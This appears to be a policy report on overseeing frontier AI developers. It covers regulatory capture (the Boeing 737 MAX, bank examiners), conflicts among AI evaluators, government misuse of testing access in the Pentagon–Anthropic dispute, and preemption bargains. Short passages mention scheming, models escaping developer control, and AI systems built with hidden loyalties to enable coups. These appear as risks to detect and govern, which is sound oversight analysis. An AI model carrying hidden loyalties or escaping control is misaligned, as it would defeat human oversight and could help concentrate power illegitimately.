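The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the inspecting. Under a program dating from 2005, Boeing appointed, managed and paid about 1,500 "authorized representatives", who checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 employees, or one for every 33 representatives.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, new software that pushed the plane's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA came to know less about the design as it delegated certification work to Boeing. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to the company. By November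 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. The representatives did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In 2013, one of them also approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, after Boeing staff worried that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training.

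Under the older system, individual representatives dealt directly with an FAA contact. The 2005 program put Boeing managers between them, partly to spare FAA specialists from too many questions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. Career government officials also documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing over the agency's own engineers.

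The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed regulatory capture. Good Morning America quoted the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, as denying that the system was broken, though he accepted that it could improve. Understaffing explains some of the failure, and in a review, international aviation authorities thought FAA engineers may have been too little involved to have the technical insight to judge the MAX. But the managers who overruled their engineers already had the engineers' analysis, so neither ignorance nor understaffing explains those decisions.

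No AI bill would let developers' employees act as federal inspectors. The closest parallel to Boeing is an inspector who relies on the developer's monitoring tools and safety staff to decide which incidents deserve attention, because company employees would still filter the information the inspector receives.

### A measurement of leniency at American banks

Comparing regulators is usually misleading because companies often choose who regulates them, and a lenient agency may simply attract weaker companies. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing state and federal examiners at the same banks. A 1994 law led them to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Because the schedule did not depend on a bank's health, both sets of examiners should on average have found the banks in the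 same condition.

"Inconsistent Regulators: Evidence from Banking" (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2014) covers bank examinations from 1996 to 2010. Each examination ended in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for management, the part of the rating that depends most on judgment.

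Leniency probably did harm. A one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was associated with a 40% higher chance that the bank would later become a "problem bank", one that regulators consider in severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that leniency caused the distress, and that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero.

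The study then tested three explanations for state examiners' leniency: control, confusion and corruption. The control explanation was that state officials protected the local economy, and a one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment made state examiners about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones. The confusion explanation was that states lacked resources or skill. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were stricter, but the number of examiners per bank made no difference.

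The team counted the hope of a job in banking as a form of corruption, and used online résumés to measure how many of each state's examiners later moved into finance. States with more such moves had stricter examiners, perhaps because banks hired the ablest people. The paper's conclusion had changed since an earlier version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), whose abstract named regulatory capture as one possible explanation. The later version still contains an ambiguous result. State examiners were especially lenient toward large banks, which pay higher fees but also employ more people and are harder to understand.

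The control result may matter most for AI. A government that sees its developers as national champions has a reason to be lenient even without bribes, job prospects or friendships. CAISI's mandate includes protecting American AI companies from foreign rules.

### Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

Few people can judge a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a company that builds one. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that it takes no money from frontier developers. Defenders argue that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited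 to the work.

Inspectors who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own or a spouse's finances. It does not cover private evaluators, so their contracts would need a similar rule.

Developers can also influence inspectors more subtly, through the access they provide. METR refused developers' money but accepted computing credits from OpenAI. The credits made nobody richer, but a company that supplies them can limit how much analysis takes place. METR's drafting was also influenced by a worry about deterring other companies. This worry resembles the one on Segarra's recording, and METR had no legal power to fall back on.

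Informational capture has already nearly happened. A less experienced team than METR and Redwood's might have missed the gaps in OpenAI's first batch of transcripts and based its conclusions on that batch.

Cultural capture is a reasonable worry for evaluators who now have desks at Anthropic. They share a profession with the staff around them, may admire them, and will make friends with them. There is no good evidence yet that these ties have changed a finding, and METR's heavily redacted October study of Anthropic is a poor test of whether they have.

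Some critics argue instead that evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats catastrophic AI risk as one of its main causes. This would not be regulatory capture, because the movement is not the regulated industry. Kwak's mechanisms could still operate, since people adopt the views of their own group, commercial or not. Evaluators would then probably focus too much on some dangers, such as scheming, and too little on others, such as ordinary fraud. The evidence so far does not show a simple bias toward alarm, since METR's verdict on Anthropic's monitoring was fairly mild.

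Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies, and that one alternative is businesses that already test AI for clients. Large consulting firms have fewer ties to the movement but more commercial ties. Accenture, one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, also partners with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers.

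### Five remedies

Rotating inspectors breaks up friendships, but it also loses knowledge about the company. Staff shortages can erode the rule, as when the nuclear regulator recently lengthened inspectors' tours. Rotation also does little if the problem is the agency's own culture, as Beim thought it was in New York. Alternating between two agencies can weaken oversight. When banks moved from joint examinations to alternating ones, Agarwal and colleagues found that the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the program, which suggests that the stricter examiner had lost influence. Banks also began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. An AI agency should therefore rotate inspectors without weakening the standard they apply or announcing whose turn is next.

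Cooling-off periods only partly address material capture. If a developer offers an inspector $600,000 a year more than the government pays, the offer is worth $2.4 million over four years. Having to wait out the first year cuts that to $1.8 million, which is still a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer. A longer ban covering only the companies the person inspected would reduce the motive further and leave other employers open. However, protecting trade secrets calls for a ban that also covers rival developers, which would discourage more recruits. The bank study gives reason not to assume that such bans make inspectors tougher, although it compares states and so cannot show how an individual behaves while negotiating for a job.

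Paying inspectors independently of the developers they inspect has the best support, because it was one of the reforms that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital when they misjudge a developer. This would give insurers a financial reason to be accurate, but only up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that can lose at most $1 billion has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. Neither independent pay nor insurance would prevent cultural capture.

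Public reports let outsiders notice when findings are suspiciously mild, but a final report does not show what managers removed from the draft. A better rule would require the agency to record each finding an inspector proposed, any decision to drop it and the reason, and to publish that record once the company had fixed any security flaws. Under that rule, managers at the FAA and the New York Fed would have had to explain in writing why they overruled their experts. Inspectors might write more cautiously if they expected publication, so the agency should protect them from dismissal over good-faith findings.

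Outside audits of the inspectors help only if someone is required to act on them. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in 2011 that some FAA offices were not dealing effectively with poorly performing company representatives, five years before Boeing took over most of the MAX work. The New York Fed had Beim's report two years before it hired Segarra. A law could require the agency to respond publicly to each audit by a deadline.

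An audit could also measure leniency directly by having two teams separately grade the same agent transcripts. If they disagreed about one in ten, 1,340 transcripts would yield 134 disagreements, about enough to detect a 62–38 split in one team's favor toward the company with 80% probability. The comparison would miss any bias that both teams shared, so one of them should include people from outside the AI field, such as air accident investigators. Copying the bank study would take much longer, because it would need about 134 downgrades to detect the same split. Five developers examined twice a year would produce ten ratings a year, so this would take more than 13 years even if every rating were a downgrade.

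## Misuse of access by governments

Misuse of access means using it for a purpose other than the one that justified it. It differs from regulatory capture, in which a company gains influence over its regulator, because here officials use the regulator's powers for their own ends. For example, a government tester might find that an unreleased model can break into a common office router. Telling the developer and the router's maker serves the purpose of the test. Passing the method to a hacking unit that wants to break into a foreign ministry's network is misuse, even if the spying is lawful, because the developer did not provide its model for that purpose.

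Misuse is hard to identify when nobody has stated the purpose of the access. The administration's testing program measures models' hacking ability, but the official who announced it gave no immediate details on how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it forbids using a submitted model for anything besides testing.

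### Spying, cyberattack and war

Testing can give officials things that ordinary customers lack. They may get a model before its release, with its refusals switched off, and they learn which prompts and tools bring out its strongest abilities. Testing a model's hacking ability also produces working attacks, which an intelligence agency could use.

There is no public evidence that an American agency has used a model in an operation after receiving it for testing. Agencies do use the same companies' models as customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for the Department of War allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The court also cites news reports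 that the NSA began deploying Claude Mythos around April. The NSA's director decides which models need review under the June executive order. The NSA therefore judges models and reportedly uses them, but any claim that access for testing has aided operations is an inference from that overlap.

A government that can buy a model could still gain from misusing a test copy, because customers accept terms of use and usually get a model with some safeguards. None of the June order's requirements for models under review clearly limits what officials may do with those models.

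The conflict of interest is sharpest over software flaws, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it finds a flaw, it can tell the software maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or it can keep quiet and go on using the flaw, at the risk that someone else will find and use it too. Under a White House procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies weigh these interests case by case. In 2017 hackers published EternalBlue, an NSA tool for attacking Windows that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years. Other attackers built it into WannaCry, malicious software that hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals.

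AI weakens the case for governments keeping software flaws secret. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders discover only about 6% of a stockpile of secret flaws each year. That low rate made it reasonable to risk keeping them secret. But suppose a model finds a particular flaw in one attempt out of 20. A foreign agency that makes 100 independent attempts with a comparable model has a more than 99% chance of finding it too (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>). Rivals with comparable models are therefore likely to soon find the flaws that a model discovers during testing.

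Defenders of the NSA's double role argue that people who attack networks write the best hacking tests. They can also cite the agency's 2015 statement that it had disclosed more than 90% of the flaws that went through its internal review, though that figure doesn't show how long the agency used them first. When the White House was considering review by intelligence officials in May, Hatheway argued instead for building testing capacity outside both the industry and the intelligence agencies that could also examine matters such as privacy.

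### Pressing a company over its speech and contract terms

An official who can delay a model, cancel a contract or publish a damaging finding can use that power to force unrelated concessions from a developer. The best-documented example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, though that dispute was about the Pentagon's access to a model as a customer, not as a tester.

Anthropic's contract terms barred the Department of War from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model or block a forbidden use, so the limits were only contractual. In fall 2025 the department asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that surveillance law had not caught up with AI and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control.

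On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to defense.

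The department used two supply chain laws against Anthropic, and the company sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under one of the laws. She canceled the designation under that law and the ban on contractors, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied partly on the claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already in military use, which the department later dropped. The memo's author called the company an unacceptable threat, and the formal designation was complete the next day. The day after that, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here"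 on a contract. The government's appeal was still open in October.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the designation. One of the three judges dissented.

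In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of purchases covered by the 2018 law, but the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic has no effect unless the government wins its appeal.

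The government's best argument is that an army must be able to choose its suppliers and rely on them. At the hearing in May, Katsas and another judge stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin accepted that the department could choose any vendor. But ordering a shipbuilder not to use Claude for its payroll goes far beyond choosing a supplier. The threats, dates and public statements are documented, but the two courts disagree on whether they amounted to punishment for speech.

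Inspectors' files could make this kind of pressure more effective. The case against the company was thin partly because the department had little evidence that Anthropic's models were unusually risky. An administration with officials inside the company could have chosen the worst incidents from its internal records and ignored similar ones at its rivals. Pressure from one agency can also spread to others that work with the company on safety. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for nuclear conversations, issued stop-work orders to the company after the president's announcement. The Commerce Department's export controls on Fable and Mythos in June also affected Anthropic, but their only publicly known link to the Pentagon dispute is timing.

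### Favoring one developer over another

Officials could favor a company by reviewing its models faster than a rival's, or by giving it information that inspectors learned at the rival. A month's delay could cause a developer to lose its lead, and it would be difficult to prove that the delay was deliberate.

The most suggestive episode is OpenAI's deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, announced within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei attributed Anthropic's treatment partly to its support for AI regulation and its failure to support President Trump. The timing of the deal is documented, but Amodei's claim about motive is an allegation by a competitor with a stake in the matter. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic would not.

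Other evidence counts against consistent favoritism. By April the government was discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, and officials invited the company to the White House meeting on the testing framework in August. Different treatment can also reflect different risks, since a model that is unusually good at hacking warrants a longer review.

Publishing how long each review took would make crude favoritism visible. Suppose officials review five comparable models from each of two developers, and all five reviews of one company's models are shorter than all five of the other's. If the order were random, the chance of such a split in either direction would be 1 in 126 (2 of 252 possible arrangements). Officials might have a good explanation, but they would have to give it. Publishing review times would not reveal whether inspectors had passed on a rival's secrets.

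### Concentrating power in the executive

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story, published by ABC News, also describes critics' fears that the executive branch is politicizing decisions about AI safety and that someone could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. It does not report that anyone has altered or muted findings. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

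CAISSI may have stopped publishing evaluations before the request to report to the White House. Members of Congress were already asking about the halt in August. There is no public evidence that the halt and the request were causally linked.

An open, formal reporting line would provide the same benefits as the new arrangement. Some people think closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money, which is plausible for an agency with a small budget and no permanent director. A White House office could also help it get classified data from other agencies. But when a request is informal, staff may not know whether they can refuse it, and Congress has no written order to examine.

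Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a much more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organization Forethought. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might be able to seize power without them. They identify three conditions that would make this easier: AI systems that obey particular leaders instead of the law, hidden loyalties built into a system, and exclusive access to powerful abilities such as hacking or weapons design.

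Government access can contribute to all three, depending on what officials may do:

| What officials may do | Example | What it adds to their power |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | Incident tickets and command logs | Information they could use to pressure the company |
| Use a model | Queries to an unreleased model with its refusals off | Abilities that courts, Congress and political opponents lack |
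| Change a model | Fine-tuning a copy of its weights | The chance to make it obey them or to build in hidden loyalties |

An inspector checking how a company uses its agents mostly needs to read records. Testers have to use the model, but they rarely need to keep a copy of it. Davidson and colleagues want both the executive and the legislature to have the technical skill to oversee developers, and they want independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties.

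Keeping officials out would leave the same abilities with unelected company executives. Davidson and colleagues worry about those executives too. Hegseth made a similar argument against Anthropic when he wrote that the president and the people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. Hatheway agrees that safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge, but she thinks review by intelligence officials under industry influence would be no better.

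An elected president has a stronger claim to power over frontier AI than a developer's chief executive does, but the president's misuse of it would be more dangerous. The president already commands the army and the federal police, while a company must obey laws that the government enforces. Giving exclusive access to a few White House officials therefore carries a greater risk of a coup than giving the same access to several institutions that can contradict one another. A developer would be more dangerous than the president if its AI could overpower the police, and the need to detect such a developer in time is a strong reason for outside access.

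### How well the safeguards work

Even strict limits on the purposes of government access can fail in practice. FBI staff may search foreign intelligence databases for information about Americans only for certain purposes, but a surveillance court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches in 2020 and early 2021. After the FBI changed its software so that staff had to opt in to searching this data, searches about Americans fell from about 3 million to 119,000 in a year. The software explains only part of the drop, because one large cyber investigation had inflated the earlier figure. The equivalent for AI would be to keep a test model on servers that accept only approved tasks and delete it when the test ends.

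Congress can remove limits on how agencies use the information they collect. In 1942 it lifted the confidentiality of census records for the war effort, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Deletion rules offer some protection against future laws, because officials cannot hand over a model or file they have already deleted.

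**Separating testers from users** addresses the NSA's conflict directly. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the agency's defensive branch elsewhere. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive work. Under separation, NSA staff could still contribute their expertise by writing the hacking test, while a civilian agency ran it, returned only scores to the NSA, and reported flaws to software makers by default. An official who wanted to keep a flaw secret would then have to justify the secrecy to people who had no use for the flaw.

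Access logs help most against staff who misuse their access on their own initiative. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported to the Senate 12 confirmed cases in ten years of staff deliberately misusing surveillance systems, some of them to look up partners. Several came to light only because the employee confessed. Someone outside the team has to read the logs, and an independent auditor would be a better choice than the developer, who would see the government's test questions. Logs offer little protection when a senior official has ordered the misuse, because the entries will look like authorized work.

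Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can investigate such orders, but the president can fire the inspectors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Courts constrained the government in the Anthropic dispute. Lin temporarily blocked its actions 27 days after the president's order, although her final judgment took six months. Anthropic had the money to sue, and the president and Hegseth had posted their reasons online. A smaller company that officials pressed privately would have neither the money nor the public statements to use as evidence. Judges also defer to the government on security. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed what it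 called a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances against interfering with military decisions during a war.

**Reports to Congress** work badly if officials choose what to include. Before designating a supply chain risk, the secretary of war must conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and must explain the decision to congressional committees. Hegseth's letters did not describe the alternatives the department had considered, and the government later conceded in court that it had made procedural errors. Similarly, agencies have disclosed how many secret software flaws they reported to software makers in 2023 (39), but not how many they kept secret.

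A stricter law could require each report to list the models officials received, how many days each review took, who used the models and why, and which flaws officials kept secret. It could also end the government's access automatically if a report were late. The Government Accountability Office could check the reports against the logs. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term, so the office would be harder to silence than a watchdog inside the executive branch.

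## Regulatory relief or liability protection in exchange for access

A company that worries about leaks or hostile officials may still give the government access to its systems if it gets something valuable in return. Legislators can offer preemption, which replaces state laws with federal law, or a safe harbor, which shields a company from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. Officials can offer faster permits, electricity or help against spies. Since June 2026 the American government has also relied on the threat of another export order, which a company can make less likely by submitting its models for testing.

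Preemption protects every company, including one that hides its problems. Congress can use it to win support for a law that binds everyone, but cannot withdraw it from a single developer that turns an inspector away. But the government can offer one company a safe harbor or a power connection on condition that it cooperates.

### Preemption as the price of a federal law

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, proposed that developers accept licensed verifiers and federal reporting duties in exchange for a three-year ban on states enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock describes how Jay Obernolte, who had supported blocking state AI laws with almost nothing in their place, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the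 bill.

The public would have gained a stronger regulator. The draft authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing center, ten times its present budget, and let it write detailed rules for audits. Developers that broke the safety requirements could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reported. But the duties would have expired after three years, along with the preemption, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

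Supporters argued that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty, so Americans' protection should not depend on where they live. Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. The draft defined development so broadly that it covered choosing training objectives and deciding whether a model was safe to deploy. Courts would probably consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court did so when it struck down part of a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. Under that approach, the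 draft would have displaced a Texas ban on building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps some states' rules on children's chatbots.

The loss of future state laws was larger. Bullock expected growing risks to make stricter state laws possible in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the draft would have blocked them. The federal half of the trade was also uncertain, because the draft did not make clear what would happen to a developer whose verifier found its protections inadequate. Bullock would have accepted one-to-one preemption, in which a federal audit rule replaces only state audit rules and a federal reporting rule replaces only state reporting rules.

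A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had already run ads in Trahan's home state against preemption, called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

The FRONTIER Act of July narrowed the trade. It would still have displaced the three states' frontier laws, but it spared child safety laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill aims to set uniform standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that paired an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies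 and a power to block unsafe models.

By December the leading bills no longer included the offer. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. That summer's break-ins and warnings from AI company employees had made safety a bigger political issue, more states were preparing strict laws, and Democrats were about to take control of Congress. Sponsors who expected to get federal oversight anyway had less reason to make concessions for it.

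They may still have to make concessions to win enough votes, because only one of the three bills has a Republican sponsor. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said in October that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level.

Companies' proposals tend to define the relief more precisely than the oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June blueprint specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would carry out the assessments. A law on those lines would give developers relief as soon as it took effect, but inspections would have to wait until those details were worked out.

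### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic held that state rules should stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own framework, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic later turned that framework into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published the text on October 16.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft bill's terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threatened to cause more than $1 billion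 in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not on child safety or civil rights.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill would give the government less power than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, without licenses or federal standards, and Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It would have to weigh the harm of a blocking order to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy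 group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that Congress should not displace state laws without creating a federal regulator that could update its rules over time. Hashim did credit the draft with good rules on company security, and with provisions on containment failures and automated AI research that the FRONTIER Act lacked.

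Cimino replied that the draft reflected only part of what the company wanted. He compared the draft's preemption provision to the Atomic Energy Act, under which federal rules govern nuclear safety, and said the damage thresholds came from California law. He defended court review as a safeguard against abuse of the power to halt models, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that officials never use that power. After the criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough". Cimino said a revision would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down.

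The government's attempts to punish Anthropic, which one federal judge found unlawful, give the company a good reason to want a judge involved, but they don't explain why a judge must rule before officials can act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. Cimino had compared the court's role to the handling of urgent workplace dangers, but Mowshowitz notes that even in those cases officials can get a temporary court order without notice to the company. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source inside the company, which strengthens the case for letting officials act first.

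The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow the blocking power would be. The reported harm was far below $1 billion, so the department would have had to persuade a judge that a far larger attack was imminent, using records that OpenAI's own staff had misread for weeks. Under such a law, an inspector could find a serious problem that the government had no power to stop. The FRONTIER Act's short provisional order followed by a fast hearing would protect a company against abuse while sacrificing less safety.

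### Safe harbors, electricity and security

Two proposals from 2025 offered protection from lawsuits instead of from state laws. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act concerned professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use AI in their work. If an AI error harmed a client, the client could not sue the developer, provided the developer had published and kept up to date a description of the model's abilities and limits and a specification of its intended behavior. Reckless or willful misconduct would end the protection. Congress has not passed the bill.

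The RISE Act would have given developers liability protection in exchange for disclosure rather than access, because the developer would write the documents itself and officials would gain no right to check them. It also has little bearing on internal deployment. Its protection would not cover claims by victims of a break-in by an unreleased model, because they are not a professional's clients, so the developer would have no new reason to reveal its internal systems.

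California's SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, came closer to exchanging liability protection for access. Under an early version, the state attorney general would approve private organizations to certify AI models. Developers could volunteer for certification and use it as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The certifier would need to examine the company. But because certification would protect developers in court, they would have even more reason to seek leniency than they do in an ordinary audit. The bill did not pass in 2025.

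Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research suggested that a developer could be open with the government about its internal systems in exchange for energy and better security. They raised this as an opportunity for partnership and did not specify terms.

Offering developers energy in exchange for access leaves victims' rights intact and lets officials refuse the next power connection to a company that stops cooperating. However, once a data center has its connection, cutting it off would harm customers and workers, so the government's leverage is strongest before construction. More electricity also lets a developer train larger models sooner, which increases the need for inspection. Deciding which developer gets power also gives officials another way to favor one company over its rivals.

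Security help is harder to trade for access. The government wants to keep foreign spies away from model weights whether or not the developer cooperates with inspectors, so a threat to withdraw protection would not be very believable. Offering security help is a more natural way to begin a relationship, because officials cannot assess a company's defenses without seeing how it stores its weights and who can reach them.

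### Three bargains that the government has already tried

#### Nuclear liability

In 1957 private insurers would cover a nuclear plant for only $60 million, and companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if damages exceed that, every owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. In the most serious accidents, owners also give up many of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

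The nuclear industry grew, and insurers paid about $71 million over the Three Mile Island accident, well within the first layer of insurance. No accident has reached the liability cap. In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act to 2065. Economists disagree widely about the size of the subsidy. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules of the time, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008.

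A company already needed a license to run a reactor, and the license came with inspection, so inspectors' access did not depend on the Act's liability protection. A company could not avoid inspection by turning down the protection. The pool also gives each owner a financial interest in how safely the others operate. An AI version would need much larger contributions, since five developers would each have to contribute more than $3 billion to reach $16 billion.

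#### Anti-terrorism products

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies feared ruinous lawsuits if a security product failed in another attack. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a company can submit a product or service to the Department of Homeland Security with evidence that it works. If the department approves, the Act limits the company's liability after a terrorist attack to a set amount of insurance. A higher level of approval gives the company a defense that a plaintiff can overcome only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in what it told the department.

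The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including security programs at sports stadiums. Their owners volunteered a good deal of information, and the fraud rule gave them a strong reason to be truthful. But the protection applies only if the secretary of homeland security declares an attack to be terrorism, and courts have hardly examined it. The best-known attempt to use it followed the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas. MGM Resorts, which owned the gunman's hotel, relied on the department's approval of its security contractor's services, but settled for up to $800 million before a court ruled on the argument.

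The SAFETY Act attracts companies that are confident in their products, which suits a government that wants to encourage good products. But an AI inspector most needs to see the companies with something to hide. The Department of Homeland Security also approves a product for several years at a time, whereas an AI developer can change an internal model every week.

#### Investment banks

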